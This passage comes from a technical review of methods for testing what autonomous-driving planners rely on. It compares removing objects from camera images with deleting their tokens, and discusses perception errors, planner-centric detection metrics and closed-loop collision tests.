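| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.759 |

The most convincing result comes from the 119 traffic lights whose colour could be determined. Removing a red light moved the plan by 0.758 m on average, and removing a green one by 0.229 m. Red and green lights probably take up similar areas of the image, so painting over them should disturb the model about equally. The difference is also in the expected direction, because a red light is a reason to stop.

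Artefacts from repainting could explain more of the other results. The object with the largest effect in its frame covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the object with the second-largest effect covered 13,932. Large objects are often close and important, but removing them also requires repainting more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would show how much the repainting contributes to the effect. Panda and colleagues report no such control and no human ratings of the edited images. The masks also follow the object's outline, so a car's shadow lies outside the mask and may remain after the car is removed.

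The object rankings also change with the random seed used for sampling. Across three seeds, an object's rank within its frame varied by 4.7 places on average. Completely random ranks among 15 objects would vary by about 7.5 places, so the rankings contain some information but a lot of noise. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. That may be true, but noisy measurements would produce the same instability. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know how far the plan moves when only the seed changes, which they don't report.

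Two other findings are also close to what chance would produce:

- The most influential object in a frame was on average 2.4 standard deviations above the frame's mean, which the paper treats as a sign of disproportionate influence. If the effects of 15 objects followed an exponential distribution, the largest would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The maximum in the SparseDrive audit had the same problem.
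- For 49.3% of objects, removal brought the model's best sampled path closer to the recorded one. The researchers suggest that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but a coin toss would give nearly the same percentage.

The researchers zeroed every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so even the reference plan for the unedited image may be a response to an off-distribution input.

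Panda and colleagues also compared the network's internal vectors for the original and edited images. At the removed object's position in the vision encoder, one minus the cosine similarity was about −10⁻⁷. This quantity can be negative only through rounding, and 10⁻⁷ is about the size of a rounding error in single-precision arithmetic, so the vectors were practically identical with and without the object. They interpret the negative value as a sign that the painted region is more consistent with itself. It seems more likely that the comparison used the wrong positions, because later parts of the network did respond to the edits.

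### Removing the object that the model gives as its reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited images to test whether a model's written reasons match its driving. For example, if a model wrote that it was moving right because of a stopped truck, they removed the truck from the image and had the model generate new text and a new plan.

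They used 349 recorded driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset and three models: AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. These models take several frames from several cameras, so the researchers removed each object from every image where it was visible. They obtained usable edits of 104 objects for AutoVLA, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 157 for Alpamayo-1.5, with roughly five to nine edited images per object.

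They checked the edits much more carefully than Panda and colleagues did. Five people rated 100 outputs from three removal tools on a scale from 1 to 5 for realism, removal of the object, removal of its shadows and reflections, and preservation of everything else. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, and the other two tools averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then corrected masks by hand and rejected edits that left visible traces, such as the red glare of a removed car's taillights.

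The painted background could change from one frame to the next without lowering the ratings, because ObjectClear edits each frame separately and the questions were about single frames. Rejecting poor edits also biases the sample towards objects that are easy to remove.

To compare models, Manalu and colleagues express plan changes as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. Blanking moved the plan by an average of 2.58 m for AutoVLA, 3.24 m for Alpamayo-R1 and 3.28 m for Alpamayo-1.5. In a separate test, they kept the images unchanged and rewrote the decision in the model's text, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". This moved Alpamayo-1.5's plan 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, a difference equal to 19.5% of the effect of blanking.

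The paper defines the same measure for object removal but reports no distances, only the researchers' observations from inspecting the outputs. None of the new texts implied that the removed object was still there, but the planned path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original text described nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, the text described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

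Blanking is a questionable baseline because blank images are off-distribution. If a model produces a wild plan when its cameras are blanked, every other edit will look small by comparison. The percentages are useful for comparing edits to one model, but less useful for judging whether an effect is large enough to matter on the road.

The choice of objects also limits what the study can show about planning. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side announced in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, so its text doesn't reliably show what its plan depends on. An object named in the text may have little influence on the plan, and a model may brake for a facade without mentioning it. Panda and colleagues also didn't remove any facades, because they edited only objects that a standard detector could find.

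### Total effect and planner-only effect

Even perfect image edits and perfect token edits would often give different answers, because they estimate different quantities. Let x be the camera images, g the perception stages that turn them into tokens, and f the planner. Let m delete the object's token, and let x′ be the images the cameras would have recorded without the object. Then

planner-only effect = ‖ f(g(x)) − f(m(g(x))) ‖

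total effect = ‖ f(g(x)) − f(g(x′)) ‖

Guo and colleagues estimated the planner-only effect for SparseDrive. The two image studies reran everything, so they estimate the total effect.

In an invented example, a van blocks the lane in 100 frames. The detector finds it in 70 of them, and deleting its token in those frames moves the plan by 6 m. In the other 30, the van has no token, and for now we assume that the planner has no other information about it.

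| Frames | Van's token deleted | Van removed from the image |
|---|---|---|
| 70 in which the detector finds the van | 6 m | 6 m |
| 30 in which it misses the van | No token to delete | 0 m |
| Average | 6 m | 4.2 m |

Both averages are correct. The planner depends strongly on the van's token, but the complete system depends less on the van because it sometimes fails to detect the van. Someone who measures only the 6 m average will overestimate how reliably the car reacts to vans.

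The 4.2 m average isn't enough either, because a system that always detected the van and changed its plan by 4.2 m each time would have the same average. That system would react weakly but consistently, whereas the one in the table drives on as if the road were clear in 30% of frames. A researcher needs both measurements, or at least the total effect in each frame, to tell the two systems apart.

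In the table, the total effect is the detection rate times the planner-only effect. This is no longer true if the image can affect the plan by other routes. SparseDrive's ego feature comes partly from the front camera, so removing an undetected van might still move the plan by, say, 1 m. The average total effect would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 m.

The van might also hide a cyclist. If the van weren't there, the detector would find her and the planner would slow down for her, so the total effect of removing the van might be only 2 m, even though deleting its token moves the plan by 6 m. The 2 m is correct for that street, but the image doesn't show the cyclist, so an inpainting tool will probably paint an empty road. A simulator can render the scene again without the van, including whatever was behind it.

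Both kinds of edit can miss an object's earlier influence on the plan. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving models, distinguishes objects that still constrain the vehicle from objects that only triggered its current manoeuvre. If the vehicle has begun to swerve around a pedestrian who has since left the road, removing her from the current moment leaves the plan unchanged, although she caused the swerve. Manalu and colleagues removed objects from all the input frames, which helps, but they kept the record of the vehicle's own motion. If the vehicle had already started braking for the truck, the model still received a record of that braking after the truck was removed.

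### What token edits do better

Deleting an object's token changes one part of the planner's input and leaves the rest identical. It also avoids having to fill in the background behind the object. When a van is edited out of the image, the planner may respond to its absence, but the detector may also have reacted to a strange texture and shifted a lane line. Gerstenecker and colleagues similarly point out that the causes of driving failures are harder to find when a perception module adds its own uncertainty.

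Token edits are also easy to repeat and practical for very large tests. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed objects one at a time from PlanT 2.0's input in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Among studies that edited images, Panda and colleagues edited 210 frames, and Manalu and colleagues had people review every mask.

With that many deletions, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could test whether high attention weights identify the objects the plan depends on, which the original PlanT study did not do. The summed attention weights identified 98.3% of the objects whose removal mattered on straight single-lane roads, but only 48.6% on straight multi-lane roads with two such objects. They also produced many false alarms. Even with the strictest cut-off, when the method picked one object on a straight single-lane road, removing that object mattered only 27.9% of the time. A test of this size with generated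 images would take much more work.

### What a deleted token can hide

The main objection to token edits is that the planner may be responding to the value that replaces the token. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a study of interventions on language models, describes zero as an arbitrary value that can push a network well outside its normal range. The SparseDrive audit may have used an even stranger input by pairing a zeroed feature vector with an intact box, a combination that training would hardly have produced. The planner's response to such an input may be as uninformative as its response to a badly painted image.

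Research on image classifiers calls this problem missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out part of an image pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made the results of a common explanation method indistinguishable from random ones. A vision transformer splits the image into patches with one token each, and dropping the tokens of the unwanted patches greatly reduced the bias.

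That is encouraging for planners that accept a list of any length, such as PlanT. But PlanT 2.0 adds a learned vector to each token according to its place in the list, so if the third of ten objects is removed and the rest move up, the seven after it get different vectors. This alone can shift the plan a little, which is why Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set their noise thresholds.

A query in an end-to-end planner may also contain information about more than its object, such as the ego vehicle's speed, while other queries still contain traces of the object after its own query is removed. So a researcher may not know precisely what information is lost, even when they specify exactly which numbers to change.

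### Checks for the replacement value

The simplest check is to repeat the deletion with other fillers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several for language models, and most have an equivalent for driving queries:

- **The average query.** It removes only what differs between queries, so it may still signal a vague vehicle.
- **A query from another scene.** It is realistic, but unless it is an unused query, it replaces the van with a different road user.
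- **The least harmful constant.** The researcher searches for the single vector that does the least damage to the network's performance when it replaces a query. Any damage that remains can't be due to a poor choice of constant.
- **The matching query from a version of the scene without the object.** This is the closest to true absence, but it requires an image edit or a simulator, and an end-to-end planner may have no matching query.

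Suppose that replacing the van's query with zeros moves the plan by 6.0 m, replacing it with the average query moves the plan by 5.5 m, and replacing it with an unused query moves the plan by 5.8 m. The planner then very probably depends on the van. If the shifts are instead 6.0, 1.0 and 0.8 m, most of the 6.0 m shift was a reaction to the zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies this check to language models by repeating its main zeroing experiments with average values. Guo and colleagues could repeat their SparseDrive audit this way in minutes.

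Another check is to delete the same number of randomly chosen tokens. If removing three random agents moves the plan as far as removing the three agents being tested, we learn little about the tested agents in particular. The SparseDrive audit contains a rough version of this check, because most of the agents that the researchers zeroed were physically implausible, and deleting them hardly changed the plan on average. This suggests that zeroing a token doesn't generally cause large changes. But the planner may give more weight to nearby agents, and zeroing a heavily weighted token may disrupt the plan more. The random agents should therefore be similar to the tested ones in distance and detection confidence.

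CADET's synthetic test inserts an irrelevant object, which avoids the problem of representing absence. In PlanT 2.0, this only requires adding a box. In SparseDrive, the researcher also needs a realistic feature vector for the object. It could come from a real detection in another scene, but it will still contain some information about the surroundings there.

Random masking during training is the most thorough remedy. It regularly replaces some tokens with a learned null token, so the planner learns what a missing object looks like and deletion is no longer off-distribution. But this requires retraining, and, as with DriveInsight's masking, the training may change what the planner relies on.

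*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a lighter correction, which freezes the original model and fine-tunes only a linear layer on its outputs. This may not transfer to planners, because a linear layer could correct a constant drift in the waypoints but probably not a switch from one candidate path to another.

Image edits need similar controls. Besides repainting empty patches, a researcher could remove the same object with two different tools and compare the plans. The best reference is a photograph of the real scene without the object. *ObjectDrop* (2024) collected 2,500 such pairs to train a removal tool, using a camera on a tripod and taking the object away between shots. This doesn't work in moving traffic, but for a parked van, a researcher could photograph the street before and after the van leaves, paint the van out of the first photograph,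 and compare the planner's plans for the two empty streets. Any difference beyond sampling noise and small changes in the light would come from errors in the painting.

### Both edits on one planner

A short literature search found no study that removed the same objects from both the images and the tokens of one planner. Guo and colleagues call query edits complementary to photorealistic ones and list combining the two as future work.

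The closest experiment is by Gagvani and colleagues, who compared image edits with changes to learned features inside a single-camera planner. They turned green lights red, added stop signs and pedestrians, and measured how each feature responded. Then, without editing the images, they increased the features one at a time and measured the change in braking.

If both methods identified the same causes, directly increasing a feature that becomes more active when a light turns red should make the planner brake. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, against about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the image edits accounted for only about 3% of the variation in braking.

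This weak agreement doesn't show that either method is wrong. Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect image edits may have distorted the results. An image edit also changes many features at once, and the effects of those changes on braking may partly cancel out. Route and past motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features, and the image alone for only 14%. None of the features represents a single object, so the experiment can't show whether deleting a van's token has the same effect as removing the van from the image.

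In a simulator, a researcher could compare these interventions directly by computing four plans for each of several hundred vehicles: one for the original scene, one with the vehicle's query deleted, one with the scene rendered again without the vehicle, and one with the vehicle painted out of the original images. If the plans from the painted and re-rendered images differ, painting isn't a reliable substitute for real absence. If the plans from query deletion and re-rendering differ in frames where the detector found the vehicle, deletion doesn't reproduce the vehicle's absence, either because of the filler or because information about the vehicle also reaches the plan by another route. Repeating the deletion with other fillers would help separate those explanations.

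UniAD already runs in CARLA, so the experiment wouldn't need a new planner. However, on average it completes only 1.42% of the distance on CARLA's long validation routes. Comparing single plans doesn't require it to finish a route, but auditing such a weak driver would reveal little about how a good planner uses its queries. A first test should therefore use short scenes that UniAD handles well.

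## Perception errors that token edits do not reproduce

Deleting a token shows how the plan changes when the planner loses one detected object and keeps everything else. Real perception systems can fail in more complicated ways, such as having no category for an object, placing it half a metre from its true position, or losing it for two seconds and then detecting it again. Because token edits are made after perception, they leave out these errors unless the researcher adds them. Token edits are more useful for studying crashes that happened even though perception worked.

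### Objects without a token

PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hits fences on some rural roads in CARLA. Oncoming vehicles in these scenes encroach slightly on the ego vehicle's lane, so it has to move over, but a fence on the right limits how far it can go. The expert takes the fence into account. Gerstenecker and colleagues gave PlanT 2.0 no input that represents fences, and its top-down road image is too coarse to show them. Adding many small objects as tokens would require much more computation, because the transformer's computation grows with the square of the number of tokens.

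Deleting the oncoming car's token would probably change the path, correctly showing that PlanT 2.0 moves over for the car. But no deletion could show that it moves over too far, because the fence that should limit the move isn't in the input. Inserting the fence as a static object wouldn't be a fair test either. Every static object in training belonged to a construction site, so the planner might change lanes in response.

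PlanT 2.0's input also omits pedestrians while they stand still. Gerstenecker and colleagues left them out to prevent a deadlock in which the planner waits for a pedestrian to cross, but CARLA does not start the pedestrian until the vehicle comes closer. Because a person waiting at the kerb therefore has no token to delete, deletion cannot test whether PlanT 2.0 slows down for them.

In an end-to-end planner, the training labels influence which objects get a confident query. Holtz and colleagues found unlabelled parked vehicles in Bench2Drive's training data for every CARLA town except Town12 and Town13. Many boxes for pedestrians and traffic signs were also misplaced. Training on this data rewards a detector for reporting a parked car in one town and penalises it for reporting a similar car in another. Holtz and colleagues warn that a planner could learn shortcuts from this, such as distinguishing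 static cars from moving ones, and collected their own data instead.

A detector trained on such labels might give the parked van from the first section a confidence of 0.1. The van could then fall outside the 50 most confident agents, the only ones the CADET audit deletes. The audit would have no result for the van, even if its features still reached the plan by another route.

### How real detections differ from a deletion

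In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) connected PlanT to 16 lidar detectors in CARLA. Their pipeline discards detections with a confidence below 0.3 and links the rest from frame to frame. PlanT receives an object only after the pipeline has tracked it for four consecutive frames. The pipeline calculates the object's speed by dividing the distance between its last two detected positions by the time between them.

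A small error in position can become a large error in speed. The lidar rotates 20 times a second. If the pipeline runs at the same rate and the detected centre of a parked van jumps by 10 cm between two frames, the calculated speed is 0.1 m / 0.05 s = 2 m/s. PlanT then receives a token that describes the parked van as pulling out. Deleting the van's token does not show how PlanT reacts to this false speed.

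The timing of missed detections also matters. Suppose a detector misses a car in 40 of 200 frames (20%) over ten seconds, and each miss restarts the count of four.

- If the misses are scattered at random, the car reaches PlanT in only 0.8⁴ = 41% of frames and keeps appearing and disappearing.
- If all the misses fall in one stretch, perhaps because of low sun, the car is absent for 43 frames in a row. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle travels more than 21 m in that time.

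The detection rate is 80% in both cases, and removing the car's token from a single frame resembles neither of them.

Errors are also correlated across objects. Artificial rain lowered VAD's detection score by more than a third in the test by Li, Yu and colleagues, and rain affects every object in view. If a detector misses each of two cars stopped side by side in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, it misses both in 1% of frames, but if heavy rain causes the misses, it could miss both in up to 10%. Tests that delete one token at a time don't cover frames in which both cars are missed, where neither detection is left to make the planner stop.

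Other errors shift the whole scene. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) installed published detectors on a test vehicle whose cameras differed from those used in training. One detector placed vehicles within 10 m at a median of 92% of their true distance, even after they re-rendered the images to imitate the original cameras. At that ratio, the van from the first section would appear 8.3 m ahead instead of 9 m. Another detector gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 m/s. It was trained on two frames a second but received ten on the test vehicle, so it divided small position errors by a much shorter interval.

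A researcher can imitate some of these errors by adding random noise to the tokens or swapping an object's class, say from emergency vehicle to ordinary car. But independent noise would lack the timing and clustering of real errors. A more realistic method would be to run a detector on recorded drives and replace one object's true token with the detected version for several seconds, including the frames in which the detector loses the object. If all other tokens kept their true values, the resulting change in the plan would measure the effect of the detector's errors about that object.

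### PlanT with a detector

Renz and colleagues ran PlanT both with true objects and with a perception module that uses a camera and lidar. With the perception module, the driving score fell from 81.36 to 57.66, and collisions with vehicles rose from 0.31 to 0.97 per kilometre.

Detection errors account for only part of this loss of 23.7 points. The perception module also has to predict the route, doesn't detect vehicles behind the ego vehicle, and covers 16 m to each side instead of 30 m. A version of PlanT with true objects but no rear view scored 72.86, so the missing rear view may explain 8.5 points. The narrower side view, the predicted route and the detection errors together account for the remaining 15.2. The side view could account for much of that, since widening it from 19.2 to 30 m raised the score of PlanCNN, the image-based baseline, from 59.97 to 70.72.

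These scores also vary by about five points or more between evaluation runs, so the split is rough. One could refine it by first giving PlanT only the true objects in the module's field of view, then adding the predicted route. Any further drop after switching to detected objects would come from the detections.

TransFuser, the sensor-based planner on which the perception module is based, scored 47.30. PlanT did better, even with its incomplete and noisy input. Renz and colleagues note that they hadn't optimised the module for PlanT.

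### The same detections in two planners

Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of detection more cleanly. They built a benchmark from 13.2 km of recorded downtown driving and tested two planners on it, PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner, a trained network. In closed-loop runs of 16 seconds, each planner received either the true objects or the output of a real detector. "Adapted" detectors include the researchers' corrections for the new cameras, which leave the trained weights unchanged. Vehicle mAP (mean average precision) is a standard accuracy score that falls with missed objects and false alarms.

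| Source of objects | Vehicle mAP | PDM-Closed: success (%) | PDM-Closed: collisions (%) | Diffusion Planner: success (%) | Diffusion Planner: collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | | 89.7 | 6.9 | 56.8 | 29.5 |
| Position-embedding detector | 0.029 | 71.4 | 25.8 | 48.0 | 38.3 |
| The same, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9 | 15.2 | 60.7 | 25.8 |
| Anchor-sampling detector | 0.346 | 79.9 | 17.0 | 56.1 | 31.0 |
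| The same, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5 | 15.2 | 58.0 | 27.3 |
| Detector from a driving stack | 0.204 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 59.4 | 26.9 |
| The same, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4 | 12.7 | 58.9 | 27.2 |

PDM-Closed did worse with every detector than with true objects, losing between 7 and 18 points of success. Diffusion Planner did about one to four points better with all three adapted detectors than with true objects, but the table gives no uncertainty for these differences, so they do not establish that detection errors help. Diffusion Planner already collided in 29.5% of events with perfect input, so most of its failures have a cause other than detection errors. A missed car might occasionally remove the reason for a bad manoeuvre.

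Detection accuracy alone didn't predict driving performance either. PDM-Closed got its best result with the adapted driving-stack detector, which had the lowest mAP of the three adapted detectors. The kind of errors a detector makes and the planner that receives them evidently matter as much as the number of errors.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses a generative model to propose errors in the measured position and speed of another vehicle that would lead to a collision. The system simulates the outcomes and plans for the worst of them. This method identifies dangerous errors but does not measure how often a real detector makes them.

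### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed judging detection errors by how much they change a planner's output. Their method compares the planner's output given the true objects with its output given the detected ones. Ordinary detection scores penalise a missed car 50 m away in a car park about as heavily as one directly ahead.

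Their planner doesn't output a single path. For each future moment, it gives a probability for every cell of a ground grid, with cells 0.3 m wide, that the ego vehicle will be there. The metric is called planning KL-divergence (PKL):

PKL(A) = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o\*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) )

Here A is the detector, s is the sensor data up to time t, A(s) is the set of detected objects, and o\* is the set of true objects. The position of the ego vehicle at a later time t + Δ is x_{t+Δ}, and the sum runs over time steps of a quarter of a second, up to about four seconds. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

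D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

For example, suppose there are only two cells, "ahead" and "stopped", and one time step. Given the true objects, the planner assigns the cells probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A perfect detector leaves these unchanged, so the divergence is zero. If the detector reports a phantom car in front and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If it misses a car in a car park and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.002.

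Philion and colleagues applied PKL to MEGVII, then a leading lidar detector, on nuScenes. The moment with the worst score contained a false detection directly in front of the ego vehicle, which made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards. The planner predicted a stop when the vehicle should have continued. In another scene, the detector reported several pedestrians who didn't exist, but the ego vehicle was waiting at a light, and the score was among the best.

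The PKL paper also reports a survey in which people judged which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. It used 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure, ranked the two sets differently. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This supports the metric, though the errors were synthetic, and comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the ego vehicle) suggest that some participants misunderstood the task.

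A clean deletion is a special case of this comparison, in which the detector misses one object and is otherwise perfect. Philion and colleagues removed each true object in turn and found that the most important one wasn't always the closest. They also inserted false objects, one metre square, at points across a grid. The most harmful positions were mostly on the ego vehicle's likely path. Inserting a token can reproduce an error like the phantom in front of the truck, which deleting tokens can't do.

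### Does a planner-centric score predict driving?

PKL scores perception errors by how the planner reacts to them, so it inherits the planner's faults. PlanT 2.0 ignores the warning sign at a construction site. A metric built on PlanT 2.0 would therefore count a detector's failure to find the sign as harmless, and might heavily penalise the detector for missing a cone beside the road. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), a later proposal for this kind of metric, recommends verifying the planner before using it to evaluate perception, and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner.

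Schreier and colleagues tested whether such scores predict closed-loop driving. They ran PlanT with each of their 16 detectors on 36 CARLA routes and correlated the driving results with several detection metrics. Their planner-centric metrics were the average and final distances between the plans PlanT made from true objects and those it made from detected objects, not PKL.

| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
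|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Final distance between plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-centric metrics were the worst at predicting collisions, even though the same planner produced the scores and drove the vehicle. A version of average precision that weights nearby objects more heavily had a correlation of 0.955 with collisions. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-centric metrics alone.

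The order for the driving score is less certain. With 16 independent detectors, a measured correlation of 0.784 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.47 and 0.92. The 16 detectors aren't fully independent, because they are eight architectures, each at two stages of training.

Averaging may explain the weaker link with collisions. If a detector misses the car ahead for one second of a three-minute route, the plans may differ by 6 m during that second, but this adds only 6/180 ≈ 0.03 m to the route's average. A harmless 10 cm wobble throughout the route adds three times as much. The plan change r_i has the same weakness when researchers average it over many frames, so it would help to report the largest changes separately.

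### Plausibility scores that use the detector's output

CADET's plausibility score relies on SparseDrive's own detections, so a detection error can change the audit's verdict.

Suppose a car is parked half a metre outside the corridor that CADET checks. The car is 1.8 m wide, the detector's confidence is 0.9, and the car's influence is 70% of the largest in the frame. Its true plausibility is zero, so it scores 0.7 and the audit flags it. But suppose the detector reports that the car is moving towards the road at 0.41 m/s, the median false speed that Zhu and colleagues measured. Over three seconds, the predicted movement is 1.2 m, which puts about 40% of the car's width inside the corridor. The plausibility rises to about 0.37 and the score falls to 0.44, below the threshold of 0.5, so the audit misses a dependence that it should have flagged. Any false urgency would lower the score further.

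This error probably had little effect on the published audit, which used recordings at two frames per second. Zhu and colleagues found that the false speeds disappeared at that rate. The error could matter for an audit on a vehicle whose cameras have a higher frame rate.

A phantom car directly ahead causes a different problem. If the detector is confident, the phantom is highly plausible, and CADET accepts the planner's decision to brake for it. That is a reasonable judgment of the planner, because braking is the right response to its input, but the vehicle still brakes unnecessarily.

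Guo and colleagues could avoid much of this by calculating plausibility from the labelled boxes in nuScenes. They would match SparseDrive's detections to the labels and use the labelled positions and speeds. Detections without a label would be possible phantoms, and labels without a detection would be missed objects, which the current audit can't count.

### Collisions with obstacles that the network had detected

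Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, tested UniAD and VAD in closed loop in scenes that lead to a collision unless the ego vehicle reacts. To create these scenes, they moved vehicles from 14 nuScenes recordings into the ego vehicle's path using a neural renderer, a network trained on recordings of a real street that can generate new camera images of it. In the simplest type of scene, a vehicle is stationary in the ego lane, about four seconds ahead at the current speed. In the others, a vehicle approaches head-on or crosses from the side.

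The baseline is a simple rule that uses the detections of UniAD or VAD. It keeps the ego vehicle at constant speed and brakes if the network detects an object within 2 m to either side of the vehicle's line of travel and less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

| Planner | Stationary (%) | Head-on (%) | Side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, learned plan only | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
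| UniAD with collision check | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| VAD, learned plan only | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD with added collision check | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

In the stationary scenes, the rule avoided the obstacle in 90.4% of runs when using UniAD's detections, while UniAD's learned plan crashed in 87.8%. If both were tested on the same runs, then in at least 78% of them the learned plan crashed even though the detections were good enough for a simple rule to stop in time. For VAD, the figure is at least 90%.

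Ljungbergh and colleagues also measured how often the networks detected the obstacle. In the stationary scenes, UniAD detected it 97% of the time at 5 to 15 m and 98% at 15 to 25 m, while VAD detected it 100% and 96% of the time. The criterion was lenient, as a detection counted if it overlapped the obstacle at all or if their centres were less than 2 m apart. The rates are also averages over the scenes rather than counts for individual crashes. The success of the braking rule is therefore stronger evidence that perception wasn't the main problem.

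That argument doesn't apply to the other scenes. Braking alone can't prevent a head-on collision, and the rule didn't prevent a crash in any side scene either. VAD detected the crossing vehicle there only 64% of the time at 15 to 25 m, so missed detections may explain some of the side crashes.

The collision check, described earlier for UniAD, moves the finished plan away from cells that the network predicts will be occupied. Ljungbergh and colleagues built a similar check for VAD. Both reduced collisions with stationary vehicles by more than half, using information already in the networks. But the check adjusts each waypoint separately, and in some runs it pushed later waypoints to the far side of the obstacle, so the vehicle accelerated into it.

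Replacing real images with rendered ones had little effect on the planners in the original recordings. UniAD's detection score went from 0.490 to 0.489, and its average planning error rose from 1.16 to 1.24 m. Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the crashes to the difference between ordinary driving in the training data and these emergencies, rather than to the rendering. Li, Yu and colleagues found by blanking VAD's cameras that it relies strongly on its own speed, which would also lead to crashes.

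Later planners have improved on the head-on scenes. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a NeuroNCAP score of 2.38 for a planner built on a video-generating model, compared with 1.44 for VAD with the collision check. A run without a collision earns 5 points and a collision at reduced speed earns up to 4, so the newer planner avoided a collision in at most 48% of these runs.

### Using token edits to place the fault

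Token edits could show more precisely why VAD crashes into a car it has detected. A correct box shows only that the detection stage can decode the car's position from the query. The planning stage might not use the query, or the query might have too little effect on the plan.

Suppose VAD is travelling at 8 m/s and a stationary car is 20 m ahead. VAD's three-second plan is 23 m long and so ends in a collision. The researcher could try two edits:

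- **Delete the car's query.** If the plan grows only from 23 to 24 m, the query has little effect on the plan, though duplicate queries and the map queries would still need checking.
- **Replace the query** with one from an ordinary scene in which VAD brakes for a car at the same distance. If the plan now stops short of the obstacle, the original query lacked something that the planner needs, even though its box was correct. If the plan still doesn't stop, the cause is probably further along, for instance in how the planner weighs the query against the vehicle's own speed.

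Both edits measure the planner-only effect, which is an advantage here. Removing the car from the images would also change the detections, so it couldn't separate these explanations. Ljungbergh and colleagues didn't edit any queries.

A 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University tried to separate perception from planning in RAP, another learned planner. The students inserted speed limit, school zone and stop signs into camera images, and the plans changed no more than after a control edit. The features in RAP's image encoder did differ when a sign was present, so the students concluded that RAP encodes signs but doesn't act on them. That may be right, because the simplified scenes used to train RAP contain no traffic signs, but almost any edit to an image changes the features. A better test would be to check whether a small classifier can distinguish a stop sign from a blank board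 of the same size using only the features.

The same project inserted pedestrians into the road. At 3 m/s, RAP planned to stop in 48.6% of scenes. When the students set the vehicle's acceleration input to −2 m/s², as if it were already braking, the figure rose to 96.5%. They took this as evidence that perception doesn't cause the failure to stop. However, Zhu and colleagues found that a planner can learn to slow down because its acceleration input indicates that the driver has started braking, regardless of what is on the road. RAP may therefore have just continued the braking. Repeating the test with the same acceleration input but no pedestrian would show whether the pedestrian makes a difference.
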